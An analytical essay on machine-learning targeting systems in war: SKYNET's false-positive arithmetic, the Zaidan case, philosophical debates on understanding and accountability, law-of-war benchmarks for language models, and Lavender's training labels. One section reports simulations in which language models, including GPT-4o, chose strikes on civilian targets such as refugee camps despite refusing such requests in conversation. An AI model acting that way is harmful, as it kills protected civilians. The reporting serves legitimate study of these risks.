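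Systems that score people often use decision trees. A tree is a flow chart of questions such as "more than six calls to this number?", and training picks the questions that best separate the people labelled "militant" from the rest. A random forest builds hundreds of trees from different random portions of the data and combines their votes into a score. It too is fitted to reproduce the labels, though not by the step-by-step gradient rule. A phone record doesn't show whether its owner is a militant, so each label is someone's earlier judgment, as with Israel's Lavender. A model that reproduced those judgments perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

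Language models, which armies now use to translate messages, summarise intelligence and draft plans, are trained in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word (or fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The label is the word that came next, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The loss is averaged with every word weighted equally, so "launching" in an intercepted message adds no more to it than "Tuesday" in a recipe if the model gave both words the same probability.

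In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives rewards for them. The rewards may come from people who compare answers, from another model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the expected reward. This works best where someone can verify the answer. Graders can easily tell whether a summary of the evidence against a man like Christo is clear and complete, but they may be unable to find out whether he is a fighter. If they prefer confident summaries, training will make the summaries more confident.

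The case against Christo combined the output of two models, one that translated his message and one that scored him. Engineers could have optimised each model very well by its own measure without anyone having trained or tested the combination on whether the people it picks out are lawful targets.

### SKYNET: 55 million phones and seven couriers

The most detailed public figures for a system that scores people come from SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers from metadata, meaning records of which phone called which, when and from where, but not the content of the calls. They had seven phone-and-SIM pairs belonging to known couriers and wanted to search about 55 million phones and SIM cards seen in Pakistan.

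Their first method averaged the couriers' behaviour and looked for phones close to the average. With the threshold set to miss half of the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would have meant 11 million across the country. The analysts then trained a random forest on the couriers and 100,000 phones drawn at random. At the same miss rate, its false-positive rate (the share of ordinary phones it flagged) was 0.18%. Finally, they added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate dropped to 0.008%.

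A rate of 0.008% sounds superb until someone multiplies it by the number of phones:

- 55,000,000 × 0.18% = 99,000 phones wrongly flagged
- 55,000,000 × 0.008% = 4,400 phones wrongly flagged

The model would find three or four of the seven known couriers. With the better figure, that is about one known courier for every 1,250 flagged phones.

This is a little unfair to the NSA, because there were presumably more couriers than the seven it knew about, and the model was meant to find them. If the true number was 1,000, the model would flag 4,900 phones, 500 of them belonging to couriers, so about one flag in ten would be right. For half of the flags to be right, 8,800 of all the phones would have to belong to couriers. So many flags are wrong because the base rate is low. When almost nobody is a courier, even a tiny error rate among everyone else can produce more false positives than there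 are couriers.

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) put the higher figure at about 99,000 people. The NSA was scoring phones and SIM cards, and one person may have several, so the number of people could be much smaller, though it would still be in the thousands or tens of thousands.

A low base rate does not ruin every search. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live facial recognition in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of them were correct. Most people who walked past the cameras were not wanted either. But the false-positive rate was 0.0003%, about 27 times lower than SKYNET's best. (These figures do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.)

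The police software compares a face with photographs of particular people whom the police have already decided to look for, whereas SKYNET was looking for anyone who behaved like a member of a category. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025), published in *Philosophy of Science*, makes the same distinction. It argues that machine learning should at most help to identify particular individuals already deemed terrorists, and should not be used to pick out possible terrorists from a more general class. One reason it gives is that there may be no measurable definition of "terrorist" that captures what the word means. That concern seems justified for people, but it hardly applies to a detector of missile launchers.

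### How good was the test?

In 2016, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the NSA's testing. According to Nextgov, he said the agency's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records to train and test the model. He told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method, but that the training data were too few and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

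Part of this criticism may be wrong. According to the slides, the analysts held out each of the seven courier pairs in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked whether it could find the missing one. That is a normal way to test a model when examples are scarce. It is unclear whether they also held out ordinary phones for testing. If the 100,000 random phones served for both training and testing, the model could have nearly memorised that those phones were harmless, and the false-positive rate would look much lower than it was.

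Ball's complaint about the quantity of data is harder to answer. Seven examples are too few to establish a miss rate. With three misses in seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about 10% to 82%, and even that assumes the seven were typical of all couriers. They were the ones the NSA had managed to identify, and a more careful courier might use a phone differently. The 0.008% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only eight false alarms in a test on 100,000 phones.

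The NSA had another reason for optimism, because 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the full search were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection would have contained fewer than one. This is evidence that the model had found a pattern, but the overlap could partly reflect the NSA's existing suspicions. The analysts had kept the extra training numbers only if their travel looked "interesting", and other analysts may have put people under surveillance for similar travel. The 21 were also not all couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

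Whether the model had improved also depended on the measure. Adding the extra numbers cut the false-positive rate to less than a twentieth of its previous level, but the known couriers ranked slightly lower overall. The closing slide gives the improved false-positive rate and a rounded figure for the ranking, without showing that the ranking had worsened.

### What nobody outside knows about its use

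There is no public evidence that SKYNET marked thousands of innocent Pakistanis for death. According to the slides, the results were preliminary and much remained to be done. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the output. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not talking about this programme in particular.

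Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such tools supplied one source of intelligence among several. If so, the law has no special reason to treat a SKYNET score differently from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. What matters is how much weight people gave the score, and that remains secret. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, make the stronger claim that SKYNET fed a "kill list" and that drones attacked some of the people it listed. But they also acknowledge that hardly any credible information about the programme has appeared since 2016, not even about whether it has ended, so the claim looks unproven.

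Anyone at the NSA could have done this arithmetic in 2012 with the numbers on the slides. If officials ever used the scores to choose whom to attack, they could not plausibly call the false positives unforeseeable, because their own analysts had estimated the rate.

### Ahmad Zaidan, who travelled like a courier

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slide with his photograph labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a number in the government's database of terrorism suspects, so the suspicion probably did not start with the model.

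The NSA wanted to know who was carrying messages for al-Qaeda. Phone records cannot show that, so the analysts measured proxies: trips between certain cities, overnight stays, airport visits, frequent changes of SIM card, and phones that only received calls. Couriers do these things because they meet people in hiding. Zaidan also met people in hiding, to interview them, so the proxies reflected his real behaviour but wrongly identified him as a courier.

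More training would not necessarily have corrected this. The random forest was fitted to separate couriers' phones from a sample of 100,000 ordinary phones, one in every 550. Suppose that 50 reporters in Pakistan worked roughly as Zaidan did, with one phone each. There is about a 9% chance that the sample included any of them. If it included none, the model could give every such reporter a courier's score without raising its training loss. If it included one, getting that reporter wrong would have added only a thousandth of a percentage point to the false-positive rate. The people whom the proxy is most likely to get wrong are so few that they can barely affect the average loss.

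A human analyst might make the same mistake, as the people following Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul did. But an analyst who looked Zaidan up would have learned within a minute that he was a well-known journalist. Somebody at the NSA evidently had, since the same slide lists Al Jazeera as his employer. His job best explained his travel, but the analysts still presented him as a success for the method.

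Whether Zaidan counts as a success for the model depends on what the score was for. An agency hunting bin Laden had an obvious interest in a man who had met him, and bin Laden himself worried that someone might track Zaidan to a meeting. The score was arguably a good guide to whom to watch, leaving aside the ethics of spying on reporters, but it was close to worthless as evidence that Zaidan was a lawful target. Just Security points out that even proof that a man belonged to a suspect network would not settle whether he was a lawful target, because that depends on what he does.

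Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that his score had put him on a list of people to be killed. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had shown nothing that connected his score to such a list. If a connection existed, it was outside the random forest, and someone would have had to decide that a score built to find people to watch was good enough for choosing people to attack.

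## Whether learned optimisation amounts to understanding a situation

A random forest gave Ahmad Zaidan's phone a courier's score because the phone records contained nothing about what a journalist does. People who say the model did not understand what it was scoring may mean that no trained model can understand a situation, however well it performs, or that current models handle context too unreliably for anyone to risk a life on them. No test score could refute the first claim, because it is about what understanding is. The second is about performance and needs updating every few months.

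### Symbols and what they stand for

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program cannot, in principle, amount to understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People push questions in Chinese under the door. The man follows the rulebook to match the shapes to other shapes and pushes back answers that make sense to a Chinese speaker, though he has no idea what any of it means. Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also handles symbols purely by their form. If he is right, a model that sorts people into "militant" and "civilian" has learned which records go with which word, but it does not know that a militant might kill someone.

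In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk about his 2019 book, the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith divided intelligence into two kinds. He called the kind that computers excel at "reckoning". Deep learning counts as reckoning, as do older rule-based programs. The other kind is judgment, which the University of Toronto, where he taught, describes as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". According to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of the book in Philosophy Now, he did not think more computing power would turn reckoning into judgment, because he thought the obstacle was how programs engage with the world.

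Suppose a baker is wrongly labelled as a militant in the training data. A model that scores him as a militant has done well by the only measure used in its training. The score is a mistake only to someone who cares about the baker himself rather than the record of him. Smith thought judgment requires that kind of commitment to the world.

People often lack judgment too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, calls Smith's idea of judgment highly idealised. It accepts that the idea may be a fair standard for intelligence, but argues that its implications for when and how to deploy AI are less clear than Smith suggests. That seems right. The officer on the *Vincennes* who passed on false altitudes without looking at his own console was capable of judgment, but that did not save the passengers. An army choosing between a tired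 analyst and a program needs to know which would pick the wrong target more often.

### Does the law require a human judge?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, puts the claim about principle in legal terms. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) defends an international ban on such weapons. He argues that the ban would not need a wholly new principle because the law of war already implicitly requires human judgment. He finds this requirement in the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, the last of which permits only the force needed to achieve a legitimate military purpose.

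Proportionality is his strongest example, because someone has to weigh the civilian deaths against the military advantage and be prepared to defend the answer. A program can compare two numbers, but only after a person has decided how many civilian lives a bridge is worth.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a similar argument about distinction. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand the intentions behind the person's actions, "something a robot could not do".

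One objection is that the drafters of the treaties assumed attackers would be human because there was no other kind, which does not show that they meant to forbid any other kind. Asaro can answer that the words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule make no sense unless somebody does the expecting. He seems right, but it is less clear that the person must do it at the moment of the attack. A commander could decide on Monday that no strike on a tank column in a particular stretch of empty desert would kill an excessive number of civilians, and send out an autonomous weapon on Tuesday. That would be a human judgment, and probably a sound one, though a similar judgment about a city would be out of date within minutes. So Asaro's argument supports limits on where and for how long a commander may rely on a machine, but not a complete ban.

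### Acting for the right reasons

Objections like that of Human Rights Watch depend on what robots cannot yet do. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought this was a weakness because engineers might fix the shortcomings, as *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they offered two objections meant to hold however much the machines improve.

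One argument is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, because every rule has exceptions and it takes judgment to recognise them. A computer can only follow its program, so sooner or later it will make a moral mistake that a good person would not have made.

The argument that machines must make moral mistakes because morality resists codification fits older rule-based programs much better than trained models. Engineers fit a language model to an enormous number of examples instead of giving it a list of moral rules to apply. Many opponents of moral rulebooks think people learn to be good in a similar way. The model's parameters are a finite code of a sort, but no one could restate them as rules. So a trained model may still make moral mistakes, but this argument doesn't prove that it must.

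Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other objection applies even to a machine that always chooses as well as the best human soldier would. They compare this machine to a sociopath who joins the army, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but is unmoved by any moral consideration. Most people would not want to send him to fight, even though nobody could fault his conduct. They would feel the same unease about a racist soldier who obeys the law but fights because he enjoys killing a certain kind of person. The machine resembles the sociopath because it has no reasons of its own for sparing or killing anyone.

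*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, disputes this argument. An obvious difficulty is that a cruise missile has no reasons either. The three philosophers answer that a missile does not choose whom to kill, and an autonomous weapon does. That is a fair distinction, but it means that the objection barely applies to decision-support systems, where a person makes the choice and can have reasons for it. (It may apply a little. If the analyst's only reason is that the score was 0.83, it is hard to say that he is acting for the right reasons.)

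They also accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. This is a large concession, because whether to use the machines then depends heavily on error rates, which were the starting point for people who care only about performance.

### Hitting the target and choosing it

The sociologist Lucy Suchman makes a criticism that does not depend on what understanding is. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, she argues that military claims about precision conflate whether a weapon hits what it was aimed at with whether that was a legitimate target. Better guidance only makes the weapon more likely to hit what it was aimed at.

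Her evidence is a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, of 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau could identify 52 of them, or 1.6%, as high-value targets, and 724 as civilians, including 190 children. The count lists the remaining 2,565 people, more than three-quarters of the dead, as "other". They were not necessarily civilians, but their number shows how little outsiders can establish about whether a strike that hit its intended target killed the right person.

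Suchman applies the same distinction to Maven. People labelled 150,000 images by hand for its first training set, using 38 categories. She asks what those categories were and what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". If the category is bad, a model that applies it perfectly will still pick bad targets. Similarly, software engineers can check that a program meets its specification without knowing whether the specification suits the world in which the program will run.

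Suchman concludes that the problem has no technological solution, a conclusion that is more convincing for categories like "terrorist" than for missile launchers. As she recognises, her argument also applies to human analysts who use the same categories. It is mainly about what the armed forces are looking for. Even if a model understood everything about pickup trucks, someone would still have to specify which ones the law allows anyone to attack.

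### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, understanding surrender means responding properly to white flags, a man who can raise only one arm, shouting in an unfamiliar language and faked surrenders, and doing better after a correction. Their usual answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. They would say that a machine understands surrender if it can do everything that a person who understands surrender can do. Even if they are wrong, a person trying to surrender has little reason to care whether a machine that responds properly also understands.

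The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly holds that a robot that could usefully tell combatants from noncombatants would have to draw the same distinctions as a human soldier. It adds that the robot would also need to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately, because it would sometimes get those distinctions wrong. One can reject this claim about blame and still accept that the robot's behaviour is what matters to the people in the line of fire.

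A defender of Searle might reply that a system without understanding will eventually make errors that reveal the lack, doing well on familiar cases and then mistaking an inflatable decoy for a launcher. That may be true, but it is a prediction about performance that people can test.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin accepts the test and expects machines to pass it. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, he requires them to do better than the average human soldier, not to be morally perfect. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. Troops admitted to war crimes, described others they had seen and not reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. A robot would not seek revenge for a friend's death. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against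 coded legal limits and block any attack that broke them.

But his evidence is about misconduct, and most well-documented targeting errors were made by people who thought they were obeying the law. A governor that forbids attacks on civilians would not have saved Zemari Ahmadi, because it would have relied on the same mistaken assessment of his car as everyone else. It might have saved the hospital in Kunduz, because even a simple program with no understanding of what a hospital is could have checked the coordinates against the no-strike list when the staff at headquarters did not.

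The law gives Arkin some support, because it mostly judges conduct. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court martial complies with the law as fully as one who pities them. The reasonable-commander test does not measure how deeply a commander feels the value of a civilian's life. Mental states matter in a criminal trial, but the court examines the human defendant's mind. Most of the law therefore leaves open whether a machine has an inner life, although somebody must still do the weighing that proportionality requires.

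### What language models know about the law, and what they do

Testing has advanced considerably since 2012, mainly because language models can discuss a situation. Three separate tests of how models handle the law of war included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since surpassed several times, and their results at first appear contradictory.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best average score, at 95.4%, and the worst model scored 81.1%. Even the stronger models scored lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

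These scores measure knowledge of the rules. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A law student could give that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Models also recognise crude requests to break the rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that tested eight models with 322 prompts asking for help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

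In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models act in simulations rather than answer questions. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and involved six fictional countries in an air conflict, all run by the same model. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as a refugee camp or a hospital, and "dual-use" targets such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.

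| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | one-sixth | 14.77 |

GPT-4o refused almost every request to help attack civilians, but it attacked them in a third of its simulated wars. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. Random choices from the menu would include about 42 strikes on civilian targets. GPT-4o averaged 1.5, or about 0.6% of its choices. It avoided civilian targets nearly all the time, but it made so many choices that a small failure rate led to frequent breaches, much as a small error rate across 55 million phones produced many errors for the NSA.

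The model chose an option labelled "refugee camp" on the menu, so these were not misidentifications. The simulations therefore measured which targets the models would choose when given correct information, not whether they could identify a target themselves. The models chose deadlier targets as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll based on past conflicts, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll of the targets chosen rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

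Drinkall had no human players for comparison and acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. With only 30 simulations per model, LLaMA and Gemini clearly differed in civilian strikes, but GPT-4o's figure was not statistically distinguishable from either. Drinkall still concludes from the differences between models that an armed force choosing between them is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to take. Whoever signs the contract for a model makes that choice.

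*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of proportionality. It uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised, and two military-law experts annotated each one. The dilemmas include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. The benchmark scores separately whether a model mentions the legal constraint and whether its recommendation respects it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the instances where the law constrained the decision, compared with 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a device in the field.

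Li and colleagues also found that models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering, and that overall performance dropped badly when engineers compressed the models to run on weaker hardware. An army could easily test the full model at headquarters but send the compressed one to the front.

The dilemmas that *WARBENCH* lists don't include surrender or a civilian who may or may not be taking part in the fighting. There is therefore little public evidence on how models would treat the wounded man with one arm raised or the herder with a rifle on the ridge. Given a written description of the herder, a good language model might well suggest that he has the rifle to protect his goats from wolves. But a person or a model would first have to turn the drone footage into that description, and a model may describe it wrongly.

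### Seeing what is there

Current models are weakest at vision. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with only small differences between questions in the same family, and each model answered every question six times.

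On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. Most often the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they had particular trouble with partly hidden objects. An analyst would need a model to do these same tasks to find out how many people are in a courtyard and whether one of them is a child behind a car.

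Asking the best model again does not help much. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on one try and would get 97.9% if only one of four tries had to be correct. When it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong on every try. A second model can't be relied on to catch the error either, because different models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. More reasoning time helped with symbolic tasks but hardly at all with visual ones. It raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks.

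The human results count against treating this as proof that people see better. Four people answered one question from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, below the best models' score on a single try. The comparison favoured the people, since the researchers had discarded any family whose question more than one of the four got wrong, and had kept only questions that some model had failed. But the volunteers did not repeat the test, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

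Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, while the opposite was true of the models. This is a reason to have a person check the image, provided that the person examines it carefully. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

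About 8% of the wrong answers in the exam came from a different kind of mistake. The model missed a changed detail and either gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle it recognised or accepted a false premise. This looks a lot like the mistake of the crewman on the *Vincennes* who was sure he was watching an F-14 attack.

These are all general-purpose models that process everyday images or text. A detector trained only on missile launchers could perform better or worse at its task, and militaries do not publish how well such detectors perform. Language models handle context unreliably in some cases, especially with pictures and over long chains of decisions, but the best of them handle it far better than critics in 2012 had reason to expect.

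### From "does not understand" to "no one is accountable"

If Searle and Smith are right that no trained model understands anything, it makes no sense to blame the model. But people can still ask who laid a landmine, which doesn't understand anything either. To conclude that no one is accountable, a critic would also have to show that the machine has taken over a decision a person used to answer for, and that nobody else made a decision close enough to the death to answer for it. Somebody approved the target or switched the weapon on, and somebody else decided that the system was fit for use.

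If anything, the people around a machine have to do more because it lacks understanding. An officer can count on a good sergeant to stop if something looks wrong, but before sending out a machine that understands nothing, she has to think about cases such as herders and people with broken arms, and she cannot say afterwards that she expected it to use common sense. Asaro's argument has a similar implication. If the law requires human judgment, a commander who launches a weapon without exercising any has broken the law, and investigators know to question that commander.

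Others reach the same view without relying on Asaro. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, denies that killings by autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap and argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame. Reason's *Killer Robots* cites the legal scholars Duncan Hollis and Peter Margulies, who think that states and commanders could answer for what such weapons do, much as they are supposed to answer for the troops they command.

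Suchman does call algorithmic targeting "politically and legally unaccountable", but her reason is that the United States uses vague categories and keeps secret how it applies them. When three-quarters of the dead are classed as "other", outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks on them were lawful. A government could largely fix that by recording who it thought each person was, and why, and disclosing the record, whether an analyst or a program had picked the target.

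The claim about reliability matters more for accountability, though it mostly strengthens the case against the people who use the models. Once tests have shown that a model miscounts partly hidden objects, or sometimes picks a refugee camp from a list of options, officials who put it into a targeting cell can foresee such errors. People are easier to blame for errors they could foresee. The blame may fall less on the analyst, who has three minutes and a confidently worded summary, and more on whoever bought the model or set the pace of the work.

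A narrower version of the argument helps the critic, which is that models may fail so erratically that nobody could have foreseen the particular error. Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence for this. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its near-copies, and in most of the families of four near-identical questions that the better models failed, they got just one wrong. When their answers were wrong, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 7% of the time, Google's 14% and Anthropic's 39%. An analyst who read one of the confident wrong answers might have had no way of knowing that it was false.

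That could excuse the analyst, but it is a weaker excuse for her superiors. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not foresee which one he would hit. If a model misdescribes 2% of scenes and a headquarters runs a thousand scenes through it every day, the commander should expect about 20 false descriptions a day, even if nobody can predict which ones. She can slow the work down, have people check the images, or decide not to use the model for strikes.

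In the remaining case, the developers tested the model properly in realistic conditions, the commander used it as they intended, the analyst checked what she could, and the model still picked out the wrong man. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that death. The same is true of some honest human mistakes, and it would be true here even if the model had understood the scene as well as any person could. How often such cases arise depends on how carefully people test the model and examine the data behind it.

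## Training data that no one has checked

The argument's second premise is that nobody has adequately validated the training data for a targeting model. With enough effort, an army can usually validate the data for a model that finds missile launchers. This is harder for a model that scores people, because somebody has to know whether each person in the training data really was a fighter.

### Who writes the labels

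The images with the most reliable labels tend to be the ones that look least like war. On a training range, someone can walk over to a launcher and check what it is. In a war, the launcher may be under a net or half burnt, and the labeller sees only the image that the model will get. Two people can label the image separately and compare answers to catch careless mistakes, but both may mistake the same inflatable decoy for a launcher.

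When labels are applied to people, the first problem is how the label is defined. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so it employed police officers, rescue workers and clerks. According to the Israeli military's published account of its procedures (IDF, 2024), analysts may mark a person as a target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. A label that records any link to Hamas is too broad for that purpose, however carefully someone applies it, and whoever wrote the definition is answerable for that.

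Someone then has to prove that the label is true. A hospital training a model to spot tumours can check its labels against biopsies, but an army rarely has an equivalent. Its analysts have intercepted calls, informants and sometimes captured documents. After a strike the man is dead, often in a place they cannot visit, and both sides have reasons to misdescribe him. The label can stay in dispute for years. In February 2026 a critic posting on X as Aizenberg55 (2026) challenged a finding by Airwars that an Israeli strike on 10 October 2023 had killed only civilians, saying that a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad was among the dead. If the critic is right, the correct label for that man took more than two years to emerge.

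### Learning without confirmed civilians

Armies keep far fewer files on people they have cleared than on people they suspect. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, noted this problem in its review of the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. Israel's Gospel system, which proposes buildings and other objects to attack, had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected.

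Engineers can handle this situation with positive-unlabelled learning, in which they train a model on some confirmed examples of what they want to find and many people whose status is unknown. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, say that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people, works this way. Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, rely on published material. The Israeli military denies that Lavender predicts anything.

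The method has a simple piece of mathematics behind it, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto set out in 2008. Let p be the probability that a man with certain phone records is a militant, and s the probability that he is on the list of known militants. Let c be the share of all militants who are on the list. If the list is a random sample of militants, then

s = c × p, so p = s / c.

The model can learn s from the data, but someone has to estimate c. Suppose that s is 0.12 for a particular man. If the army knows one militant in five, c is 0.2 and the man is a militant with probability 0.6. If it knows two in five, c is 0.4 and the probability is 0.3. Overestimating how many militants remain undiscovered therefore raises everyone's estimated probability of being a militant. Choosing a cutoff requires c, but ranking people does not, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order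 unchanged.

The formula also depends on the known militants being a random sample, and they almost never are. Lavender was supposed to find low-ranking fighters, but a senior Israeli officer identified as B. said that "Israel didn't track them routinely" before the war. If so, the model was trained on men Israel already knew about and then used to find others. A commander's driver or brother might resemble the known militants more than a nineteen-year-old recruit does.

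### What the officers said about Lavender

B. was one of six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew site Local Call. They said the army changed its policy after the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. In earlier wars, the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to "incriminate" each one by cross-checking the evidence. After the attack, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. Analysts who had handled a few dozen names could not cross-check the evidence for tens of thousands.

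According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in the rest of the population. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to pick out other civilians whose communications looked similar.

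About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the system's sweeping use. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people. B. said that officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence, and that he spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man. Since the military wings have no women, a woman on the list was probably an error, but this check would still pass every man the system had marked by mistake.

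On days when the army ran short of targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army widened the definition of an operative, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. It also wrongly marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had belonged to a militant. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this last kind, where a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

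Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative marked. A separate program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house.

The officers' accounts don't fully agree. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks in and expanded it after that. Both accounts could be partly right if different units acted differently, but the disagreement affects any estimate of how many people died because someone was wrongly marked.

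### What a 10% error rate would mean

If 10% of the marks were wrong, the arithmetic is short:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people.

The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, published an analysis that also concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. This is an estimate of people wrongly marked, not of people killed, and nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 people marked the army attacked.

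Lavender's 90% cannot be compared directly with the rates for SKYNET, because it is the share of marked people who were correctly marked. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. If 40,000 of them were fighters, 3,700 wrong marks among everyone else would be a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% that the NSA got before it added its extra phone numbers. Lavender's marks would be right far more often than SKYNET's because fighters would make up a much larger share of the population, about one resident in 58.

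Chance alone makes the estimate slightly uncertain, but there are bigger reasons to doubt it. If the sample contained 300 people, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

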